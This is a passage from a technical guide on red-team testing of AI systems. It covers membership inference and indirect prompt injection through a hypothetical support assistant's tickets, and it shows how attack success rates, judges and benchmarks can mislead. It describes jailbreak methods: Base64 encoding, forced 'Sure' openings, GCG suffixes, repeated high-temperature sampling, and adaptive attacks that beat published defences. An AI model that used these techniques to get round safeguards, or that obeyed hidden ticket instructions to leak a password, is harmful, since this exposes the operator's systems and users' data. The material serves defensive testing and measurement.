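These poor results could have meant that the attacks were too weak, since none of the five involved training shadow models as LiRA does. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated this by training more than 4,000 language models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, so that they could run LiRA properly. (Later papers cite the same work as *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks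 on Large Language Models*, so a reader could mistake it for two studies.)

LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. They also found no correlation between the success of membership inference and that of attacks that make a model reproduce its training data. A supplier therefore can't use a good result on AITG-MOD-04 as evidence that its model won't repeat a customer's ticket word for word.

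Testing many documents together is more promising. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combine weak signals from many paragraphs and argue that membership inference does work on language models when the attacker has multiple documents to test. This could help a newspaper that suspects a developer of training on its archive, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a model was trained on one patient's record.

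The problem was still open in 2026. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) presents a new attack for people who can only query a model, and lists the scale of the training data and its overlap with unseen text as continuing obstacles. *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026) is a benchmark that attempts to control for misleading differences between text in the training data and text outside it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is a controlled study of OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data.

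This doesn't justify dropping the test for every language model. Duan and colleagues note that the more successful attacks on language models had targeted systems trained on the same data more than ten times. A model that a company fine-tunes with repeated passes over a few thousand tickets is closer to those systems than to Pythia. If the company uses a supplier's model without further training, and the supplier has never had the company's tickets, then the tickets weren't in the training data and there is no membership to infer.

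A company that does its own training can also plant *canaries*, artificial records that are easy to recognise, and check whether an attack can find them. Vassilev and colleagues say strong canaries may give a better estimate of leakage than membership inference on ordinary records. The company has to plan for this before training begins, so a tester hired just before release will usually be too late.

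### Carrying results from old models to new ones

An old experiment supports a test of a current system if the current system has the weakness that the attack exploited. The support assistant mixes trusted instructions with outside text, as did the systems that Greshake and colleagues attacked. The test is therefore worth running, even though Bing Chat, one of those systems, has changed many times since 2023. The table lists what each attack relied on and what a tester can check before citing the research.

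| Test | What the attack relied on | What to check in the current system |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Small changes to an input could alter the answer, and the attacker could search for them | Whether outsiders control the input, and whether they can obtain or train a similar model |
| Poisoning | The attacker could add to the training data | How many documents one outsider could add |
| Model extraction | The service returned detailed probabilities | What the service returns with each answer |
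| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions and outside text shared a prompt | Which outside text reaches the model, and which tools the model can use |
| Membership inference | The model had memorised its training records | How often training repeated each record, and how much worse the model does on new ones |

An attack can remain possible while its success rate rises or falls. Membership inference looked strong against small classifiers in 2016 but proved weak against large language models. The 2012 poisoning result made attacks on large models look harder than they are. A tester who assumes that newer models are safer, or more vulnerable, will be wrong about one of these attacks.

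Model size is also a poor guide to how well LiRA will work. Hayes and colleagues expected it to do about equally well on models of different sizes if they increased the training data in proportion. Instead, AUC was 0.689 for a model with 302 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million, 0.654 at 604 million and 0.553 at about 1 billion. Because AUC didn't rise or fall steadily with size, these results give little basis for predicting how LiRA would do on a commercial model many times larger.

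Mathematical guarantees carry over to other models better than measurements do. *Differential privacy* is a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the result. It puts a ceiling on the success of every membership inference attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. The ceiling applies to any model trained this way, but developers choose how high to set it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that organisations often choose loose limits to keep their results accurate, so a report that mentions differential privacy needs to give the setting.

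A test result for one version of a model may not hold for another. Companies often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a model seemed harmless at full precision but became harmful after compression. OWASP tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. If the supplier tested the full model and the customer runs the compressed one, the customer needs to repeat the test.

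## Checking attack success rates, judges and benchmarks

Test reports usually give the result as an attack success rate (ASR). When a customer repeats a supplier's test, the two rates can differ because one system is safer or because the testers counted differently.

In the earlier example, the support assistant fetched the password in three of 1,000 runs (50 tickets, 20 runs each). The ASR is 0.3 per cent if the tester counts runs and 2 to 6 per cent if the tester counts tickets, depending on how many tickets the three runs came from. Every ticket had the same goal, so a tester who counts goals could report 100 per cent.

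The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines ASR as the percentage of attacks that succeed, which would give the lowest of these figures. But in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that published jailbreak rates count goals rather than attacks, and that researchers disagree about when a goal has been met.

### How testers produce the score

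A jailbreak test starts with a set of harmful requests, called goals, such as a request for help with a phishing website. An attack method then changes each request, for example by encoding it in Base64 or adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure". Some methods change the target's settings instead.

The target is a model together with its settings, including the operator's standing instructions and the *temperature*, a number that controls how randomly the model chooses words. A judge marks each response as a success or a failure. The judge can be a person, a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model. The testers also need a rule for combining the marks into one score.

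The rule for combining results from several attacks can change the attack success rate (ASR) a great deal. Suppose testers try two attack templates on 100 requests. One template works on 40 of them and the other works on 30 different ones. The ASR is 70 per cent if a request counts whenever either template works, but 40 per cent if the testers report only the better template's result. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both rules.

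How the testers developed the attack also matters. If they tuned it on the requests used for the final score, it will probably do better on those than on new ones. The testers may also have developed it on a different model from the target, as an attacker without access to the target would have to.

### When two scores are comparable

If one jailbreak method has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.65 on a model and another has 0.40, the first succeeded more often in the test. Calling it the better method is also a claim about requests that nobody tried. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial in which 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 per cent on the standard one. Doctors use those percentages to estimate what would happen to other patients. Likewise, an ASR estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack would achieve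 a certain kind of goal.

They set two conditions for comparing ASRs:

- **Conceptual coherence:** it must make sense to compare the probabilities that the scores estimate. Nobody would compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.
- **Measurement validity:** each score must be a sound estimate of its probability. A judge that often mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones breaks this condition.

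Running more tests reduces the effect of chance but doesn't repair a failure of either condition.

Testers therefore have to say which probability they are estimating by defining what counts as a success, what range of goals the requests represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and number of attempts. The definition of success also has to be sensible. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a test that treats any response containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful, which would be precise but would not usefully measure harm.

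All six authors work for Microsoft, and they chose which well-cited papers to take examples from. The examples therefore show that these mistakes happen in respected research, but not how common they are. Most of the arithmetic is easy to check.

### Repeated attempts

In one of their examples, Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model from Meta. The researchers' own method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses words. The older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31.

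For Generation Exploitation, the researchers collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to assess. For GCG, they refined the added characters over 500 steps and then collected one response. The 0.89 is therefore roughly an estimate of how often at least one of 392 attempts works, while the 0.31 is an estimate of how often a single attempt works.

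If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attack with a 1 per cent chance of working per attempt has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. An attack that almost never works can therefore get a nearly perfect score if testers try it often enough. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but we can't tell from these two scores. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG also gets 392 attempts, using the strings from 392 of its 500 steps.

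They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model less safe. They used the same 100 requests and collected 49 responses to each one under every setting. For the 13B model, the success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts, however, rose with temperature. (On the smaller 7B model, the single-attempt rate rose more clearly as well.)

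For example, suppose that at a low temperature a model always complies with one request in five and never with the other four. Its success rate is 20 per cent, however many times the tester tries. At a high temperature, suppose it complies with each of the five requests 20 per cent of the time. The rate for a single attempt is still 20 per cent, but if the tester tries each request 49 times, every request will almost certainly succeed at least once.

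Repeating a request many times can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per request. The best method scored 0.88 on Llama 2 7B Chat, and most of the others scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the 160 requests from that study without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests.

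The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 may not mean much. But the result suggests that a paper reporting the best of many attempts should also report the success rate for the same number of plain repetitions, and readers can check whether it does.

Counting an attack as successful if any of many attempts works is reasonable when a real attacker can keep trying. A dishonest customer can file 50 tickets, so the chance that at least one works should matter more to the company than the chance that a given ticket does. If the company blocks an account after one suspicious ticket, the single-attempt rate is more relevant, unless the customer can open another account. In either case, testers should give every system in a comparison the same number of attempts.

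### Whether the requests are harmful

Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies. Without a jailbreak, single attempts at these requests had success rates between 0.31 and 0.52, depending on the model, and up to 0.94 in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests weren't harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. For example, one request in the "Adult Content" category asks how adult content creators manage their online presence, and a model can answer it without violating any reasonable interpretation of the policies.

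They then checked all ten requests in the "Political Activities" category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly break the policy, complying with two would clearly be acceptable, and the other seven were borderline. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR of over 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce an explicit ban. But a model that complied with all ten requests would score 1.0 and clearly break the policy only once.

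Many of the borderline requests ask whether the model *can* do something, such as create campaign emails for different groups of voters, so a model can say yes without writing any emails. The one clear violation was a question about how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused to answer it.

OpenAI's policy also banned "facilitating" political campaigning, so a strict reader could count general advice as a breach. Another team might therefore sort the borderline cases among the ten requests differently, which is a good reason for a report to print both the requests and the rule.

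The same problem makes comparing categories risky. If a model scores 0.8 on political requests and 0.3 on requests about crime, the political ones may just be milder. The comparison would mean more if both sets were samples of what real users ask.

A test of the support assistant can go wrong in the same way. A tester could raise the ASR by adding tickets with a hidden instruction to reply in French. The company would want to know that the assistant follows an outsider's instructions, but it would care much less about a reply in French than about a stolen password. Averaging the results for both kinds of ticket would hide how often each attack succeeds.

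### How judges distort the score

A judge can miss a successful attack or flag a harmless response, so it has a true-positive rate (TPR) and a false-positive rate (FPR), as a membership inference attack does.

Let *a* be the true attack success rate. Real successes make up a share *a* of the responses, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. Real failures make up the remaining 1 − *a*, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. With one attempt per request, the expected score is therefore:

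ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of each system's responses, but the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. The table shows the only error rates that fit those figures, applied to 100 responses from each system.

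| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge flags | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Real failures that the judge flags | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Reported ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

A report that gave the judge's accuracy as 80 per cent would be correct, and readers would still wrongly conclude that System A was safer. They need the TPR and FPR for each system. With those, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

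*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System A, the corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5. For System B, it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. The correction depends on accurate estimates of TPR and FPR.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose the support assistant leaks the password in three of the 1,000 runs, and a language model judges the transcripts. If the judge catches all three leaks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other runs, it will report about 13 successes, of which about ten are false.

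Repeated attempts make false successes more likely. If the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, 50 attempts at one request have a 39 per cent chance of producing at least one false success, so a perfectly safe model would get an ASR of about 0.39.

Testers can avoid most of this trouble with the password ticket, because the system's logs record whether the assistant called the tool that fetches passwords. The ticket that tries to get a false promise of a refund is harder to score, because someone has to decide, preferably before reading the results, whether "we'll see what we can do about a refund" counts as a promise.

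#### Judges that err more on some systems than others

There is evidence that judges make more errors on some models than on others. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often misclassified a type of safe response from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful. Such errors were rare with other models.

Changing the judge also reversed the ranking of two models in their results. With a rule-based judge, the ASR was 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT model as the judge, it was 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet. At least one judge must have been badly wrong about one of the models, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which judge.

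The attack method can also affect the judge. Some jailbreaks add a string of nonsense characters to confuse the target, which may then produce a made-up or irrelevant answer that the judge counts as harmful. This can make an attack that often produces nonsense seem more effective than it is. Huang and colleagues found that their judge had flagged some responses containing only special markers, and they removed those responses.

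*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the EU. It advises outside evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, and to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance excludes red teaming, but this advice applies there too.

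Most comparisons need the same judge throughout, but Systems A and B show that this isn't enough. The human check has to cover each system and each attack method separately. It also has to include responses the judge didn't flag, or the testers won't know how many successful attacks it missed.

### What the benchmarks contain

Many testers take both their requests and their judge from a public benchmark. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues lists several in a short section but doesn't describe their contents or weaknesses. The table covers the six benchmarks that testing guides are most likely to cite. The counts can differ between versions.

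| Benchmark | Contents | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | About 500 harmful requests, and a similar number of harmful strings for an attacker to make a model produce | Many near-duplicate requests; its usual judge only looks for phrases of refusal |
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours, including copyright violations and some that involve images | The measured ASR falls as responses get longer |
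| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics | A common set-up doesn't prevent judge errors from varying between models |
| StrongREJECT | 313 forbidden requests, with a grader that scores how useful the answer is | The grader is itself a language model and needs checking |
| AgentHarm | 110 harmful tasks for agents, with simulated tools | The user is the attacker, so it doesn't test indirect prompt injection |
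| AgentDojo | 97 ordinary tasks for agents and 629 security test cases, in settings such as email and banking | The tools and data are simulated, and may differ from the customer's system |

AdvBench, published in 2023, is the most outdated of the benchmarks. Its usual judge counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals. It therefore counts a refusal in unlisted words as a jailbreak and misses harmful instructions that follow an apology. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research in which one jailbreak had an ASR of zero on every model under this judge, but up to 0.43 under a newer one, even on GPT models. A new report shouldn't rely on the older judge, though some of AdvBench's requests may still be useful.

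HarmBench has a less obvious fault. HarmBench reports that the ASR fell when models were allowed to write longer responses, and it advises researchers to fix the length. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge makes different mistakes on long responses, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer doesn't normally make it harmless. Fixing the length makes the set-up consistent but doesn't correct any such mistakes.

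All six benchmarks date from 2023 or 2024 and are public, so developers may have trained newer models on them, deliberately or by accident. A model can learn to refuse the exact requests in AdvBench and still comply with similar ones. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. It also warns about *saturation*, when scores bunch so closely that a benchmark no longer separates the best models. If every model refuses nearly all the plain requests in a benchmark, a buyer can't use those scores to choose between them.

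#### Choosing a benchmark for the support assistant

AdvBench, which OWASP cites for prompt injection, mainly tests whether a model will comply with a harmful request. The support assistant's model could refuse every request in AdvBench and still follow a hidden instruction to look up a record and send it to an address, because that instruction can look like ordinary office work.

AgentDojo is a much better fit. Its test cases place indirect prompt injections in the data that an agent's tools return. The benchmark's code checks what the agent did in the simulated environment, so no language model has to interpret the reply. The company would still need its own tickets, because AgentDojo doesn't include the company's tools or permissions.

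#### Reviews of benchmarks in general

A benchmark has *construct validity* to the extent that it measures the concept it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They warn that a high score can be irrelevant or misleading if the benchmark's tasks are only weakly linked to that concept, and they provide a checklist for benchmark designers. Their review covers language-model benchmarks in general, so it gives readers a reason to check a security benchmark but doesn't show that any particular one is faulty.

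*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two ideas from psychological testing to 56 benchmarks. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same thing give similar results, and *discriminant validity* means that tests of different things don't duplicate each other's results. A buyer can check convergent validity informally. If one model looks safer on HarmBench and another looks safer on StrongREJECT, the results may differ because the benchmarks use different requests or judges, and the buyer shouldn't base the purchase on either score alone.

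Vassilev and colleagues say that results on defences against evasion and poisoning are "routinely incomparable" because there are too few reliable benchmarks, and they call for standardised benchmarks. Chouldechova and colleagues find a similar problem in research on jailbreaks, but they argue that even if researchers standardise everything, a comparison can mislead when the judge makes more mistakes on one system than on another.

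### When a score is still useful

These criticisms matter less when testers are looking for examples of successful attacks rather than measuring a rate, as in much red teaming. The tester then only has to show that an attack really worked. If one ticket makes the assistant send out the database password, the company has a fault to fix whether the ASR is 0.3 or 3 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude this kind of red teaming from their argument and describe its results as a form of "existence proof".

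Companies can also use an imperfect score to track one system over time. If a team runs the same 50 tickets with the same judge before every release, and the number of successes jumps from three to 90, something has probably gone wrong. Even if the judge misses a fifth of the successes, it probably missed about the same share last time.

This doesn't work if the release changes how the judge performs, which might happen if the new model writes longer replies or refuses in a different style. The developers might also have trained the model on the 50 tickets, in which case a better score could mean only that it has learned them. The team can guard against both problems by checking some responses by hand for each release and withholding a few tickets from the developers.

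Large differences between systems can also remain clear when the judge is quite inaccurate. Suppose one system scores 0.90 and another 0.05 in identical single-attempt tests, and the judge's TPR is always at least 0.76 and its FPR never more than 0.30. By the formula, the true rate is at least 86 per cent for the first system and at most 7 per cent for the second. A buyer can rely on that difference for the attacks in the test. The difference between scores of 0.46 and 0.60 could disappear completely, as it did for Systems A and B.

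Two tests don't have to be identical to be comparable. A company that operates in English and French needs attacks and judges in both languages, and it can compare the results if it uses one definition of success and checks the judges in each language. The International Network similarly allows evaluators to adapt prompts to each model when measuring the most a model can do. A tester who wants to know the worst an attacker could do can therefore tune the attack to each system, as long as the tester puts the same effort into each one.

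### What a report needs to state

A reader can use an ASR only if the report explains how the testers produced it. The table lists the details to look for, with invented entries for the support assistant.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether an outsider can obtain the database password through a ticket |
| Attacks | 50 tickets, printed in an appendix; the testers adjusted the wording on a separate set |
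| Attacker's access | Can file tickets; can't see the assistant's instructions or replies |
| Target | Model version, instructions, tools, permissions, filters and temperature, all as in production |
| Success | The logs show a call to the tool that fetches passwords |
| Attempts and combining rule | 20 runs per ticket; 3 of 1,000 runs succeeded, and 2 of 50 tickets succeeded at least once |
| Judge | A rule applied to the logs; a person checked the three successes and 100 other runs and found no mistakes |
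| Uncertainty and missing data | The range of rates consistent with the result; no runs left out |

If the testers used a benchmark, the report should also include the benchmark's version and whether they ran all of it. "Tested on HarmBench" could mean all 510 behaviours or only 50 chosen for convenience.

The testers should keep the result and transcript of every run, even if the report gives only totals. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of ASR were often ambiguous and that released code often omitted the calculation. They had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. With full records, a customer who prefers to count by ticket can do so without repeating the test.

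#### NIST's draft and OWASP's guide

NIST has drafted similar advice for benchmarks in general, called NIST AI 800-2. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff.

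According to the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the draft suggests reporting results for individual test items as well as totals. It also encourages evaluators to release transcripts and qualify their claims. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend largely the same things, but put more emphasis on defining success and on measuring the judge's errors for each system and attack.

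The draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in a study of 14 models, think it should go further. They argue that repetition should be a basic requirement because two systems with the same average can fail in different ways. An assistant that occasionally leaks the password on any ticket is harder to fix than one that leaks it on the same ticket every time, because engineers can trace the consistent fault.

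A separate publication, NIST AI 800-3, uses results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show that a more elaborate statistical model can often estimate the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods do. The next section covers how many runs a tester needs and what a tester can conclude from zero successes.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that the draft also doesn't specify how often to repeat an evaluation or what should trigger a new one. A supplier can fill this gap by stating which changes would make its score out of date, such as a new model version or an extra tool.

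OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) describes a structured, risk-based method for assessing generative AI, covering everything from weaknesses in the model and prompt injection to faults in how a company connects the model to other systems. This breadth suits a team that is deciding what to attack. NIST's draft is more useful once the team has decided to measure something, though it covers only automated benchmarks and not every kind of red teaming. A supplier could follow both guides and still choose its own judge and number of attempts, so a report that names them still needs to include the details in the table.

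NIST AI 800-2 may also change before NIST finishes it. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 still links to the January draft, so a report that cites AI 800-2 should say that it used the draft and give the date.

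## Working out what a passed test supports

Suppose the supplier repairs the support assistant and repeats the test, running each of the 50 tickets 20 times, and the assistant never fetches the password. The measured attack success rate is now zero, but the true rate could still be higher, because an attack that works once in 5,000 attempts would usually fail in all 1,000 runs. We can, however, work out how high the true rate could plausibly be.

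As in the formula for repeated attempts, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that all *n* fail is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would have given a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value left is the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper limit is:

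*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If a model refuses all 520 prompts in AdvBench, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.58 per cent on its failure rate. The exact formula gives 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. For the assistant's 1,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.3 per cent.

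The true rate may be far below the limit. But if it were at the limit, an attacker who made as many attempts as the tester would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A thousand runs without a successful attack therefore give only limited reassurance if an attacker can file a thousand tickets.

### How much a clean result should change a buyer's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result supports a claim of safety. The paper is a single-author preprint from a security company's laboratory. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and most of the figures are easy to check with a calculator.

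Kaur compares two possibilities: the system has an unacceptable failure rate, *u*, or an acceptable one, *s*. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a clean result in the first case divided by its probability in the second:

[(1 − *u*) / (1 − *s*)]^*n*

A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither possibility, and a ratio near 0 means it strongly favours the safer one. With 520 clean prompts, an unacceptable rate of 0.1 per cent and an acceptable rate of half that, the ratio is 0.77. A buyer who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower the chance of the worse one from 50 to 44 per cent, so the result is very weak evidence about failures this rare. If the rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the same result is good evidence, because the ratio is 0.07 and the chance falls to about 7 per cent.

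Kaur also calculates how often an unsafe system would pass, which the paper calls *false certification*. It takes 299 prompts to keep that rate below 5 per cent for a system that fails 1 per cent of the time, and 2,995 for one that fails 0.1 per cent. The table gives some of Kaur's results.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result: 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
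|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Comparing two systems takes many more prompts than setting a limit on one system's failure rate. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts per system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one fails more often than the other when their failure rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. A clean AdvBench result can therefore support a limit on one model's failure rate without supporting a claim that the model is safer than another.

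Kaur says that at a 1 per cent rate, 520 clean prompts carry 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This comparison is only about estimating a rate, and does not mean that the clean result would outweigh the failure. Both results are evidence for a lower failure rate, because a system that fails 1 per cent of the time should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, not one.

The calculation also depends on the two rates, which Kaur assumes. The acceptable rate matters little in the example with the ratio of 0.77. Even if the alternative were a perfectly safe system, 520 clean prompts would give a ratio of 0.59, which is still weak evidence. The unacceptable rate matters far more, and there are few published estimates of it for current models. Kaur describes the paper's figures as "defensible rather than authoritative".

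### Whether the attempts are independent

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. AdvBench, for example, contains near-duplicate prompts. Repeated runs of one ticket are even more alike.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, which Kaur applies to red teaming:

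1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of attempts in each group, and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective number of attempts. For the assistant's 1,000 clean runs, each group is the 20 runs on one ticket.

| Similarity of runs of the same ticket (*ρ*) | Effective number of runs | Approximate upper limit on the success rate |
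|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

The same clean test therefore supports limits that differ by a factor of 20. These figures are rough, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that handles the grouping directly when it matters.

Under Kaur's template for reports, testers should estimate *ρ* from the test or give an upper bound for it. They can't estimate it after a clean result, because every run of every ticket came out the same, leaving no variation to measure. They could take a value from an earlier version of the assistant that sometimes failed. Otherwise it is safest to count tickets, which gives the 6 per cent limit. Even that limit is too low if the 50 tickets are really five ideas in ten wordings each, because five independent clean attempts are consistent with a rate of up to 45 per cent.

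Published results often leave the unit unclear. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can work out the rate per prompt, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both exact numbers for a harm rate.

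The assistant's supplier could report its clean result like this: "We ran 50 tickets 20 times each and saw no successes. Counting each ticket once, the result is consistent with up to 6 per cent of similar tickets working." The 6 per cent limit applies only to the kind of ticket that the testers sampled. A clean result on hidden text in English sets no limit on how often hidden text in French would work.

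### How many repeats a guide should ask for

OWASP's AI Exchange tells testers to run prompt injection tests "multiple times" but doesn't give a number. For agents, it asks for how often testers could reproduce a finding instead of a single pass or fail, but it doesn't set a minimum number of runs. Anyone using the AI Testing Guide should check whether the individual test gives a number of runs and, if it doesn't, set one in the test plan.

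The number of runs should depend on the lowest success rate the tester wants to detect. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time, the chance of seeing it work at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.95^*n*. That chance reaches 95 per cent at 59 runs. The table gives the number of runs needed for other success rates.

| Success rate per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
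| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For the last two, we use Kaur's figures for false certification because the question is the same. If a ticket works 5 per cent of the time, the 20 runs in our example would expose it in only 64 per cent of tests.

Retests after a repair often use too few runs. Before the repair, the assistant leaked the password in three of 1,000 runs. If the repair did nothing and the supplier checked it by running each of the 50 tickets once, the assistant would still pass about 86 per cent of the time. If the three leaks came from two tickets, running those two tickets 59 times each would be a much better test, provided that each caused a leak at least 5 per cent of the time.

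When the number of runs is fixed, testers have to choose between more tickets and more repeats of each ticket. With *ρ* at 0.5, running 200 tickets five times each gives an effective number of 333, compared with 95 for 50 tickets run 20 times each. New tickets usually add more information, if they are really different. Repeats are better for measuring how reliably a particular attack works and for catching attacks that work only occasionally, but they add nothing if the system always gives the same answer to the same input.

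It would be better for a guide to print a table like the one above and have testers state the rate they want to detect, rather than require 59 runs for every fault. A fixed number would be easy to follow, but 59 runs would be too many for a trivial fault and far too few for a catastrophic one.

### Attackers who adapt

A repair can also block only the two tickets that leaked the password. The system would then pass every retest with the original 50 tickets, but an attacker with a new wording might succeed immediately. The arithmetic so far treats each attack as a random draw from some collection, but real attackers see what fails and try something else.

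Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much difference this makes. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and adapted their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. (This is probably the result that Srivastava and colleagues cited under the wrong reference number.)

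Nasr and colleagues blame the way researchers usually test defences. Many reuse a fixed set of published prompts that worked on some earlier model. Developers can study those prompts and block them fairly easily. Other researchers use an automated attack but don't adapt it to the defence, or give it little computing power. In either case, a score of zero may mean only that the attack was weak, as happened with defensive distillation in 2017.

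The study has limits that matter to someone choosing a defence:

- The 12 defences are a varied selection and not a random sample, so "most" applies to those 12.
- Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test set-up where they could, and warn that the percentages don't rank the defences.
- They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail. The results don't show how much an attack would cost a criminal.
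- They tested each defence on its own. A system that combines several defences, or limits what the model can do, might hold up better.

They did check the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge are unlikely to explain the result.

AgentDojo, the benchmark that best suits the support assistant, also comes with a fixed set of injections. Resisting all of them is a reasonable minimum, but it isn't evidence of how the assistant would handle attackers who adapt. Testers can write new attacks for the same simulated environment, as Nasr and colleagues did.

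OWASP's guidance on adapting attacks is uneven. Its prompt injection procedure has testers vary the wording of known attacks, but OWASP says that withstanding these variations has only a "limited impact on the estimated risk", since attackers can get tools that produce them. Its evasion procedure is more demanding because the tester keeps searching for as long as the relevant attacker could and would, which might take an expert several days. A guide could apply the same rule to prompt injection, so that a pass would mean that a skilled tester found no working attack in three days, rather than that 50 known tickets failed.

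#### Counting campaigns

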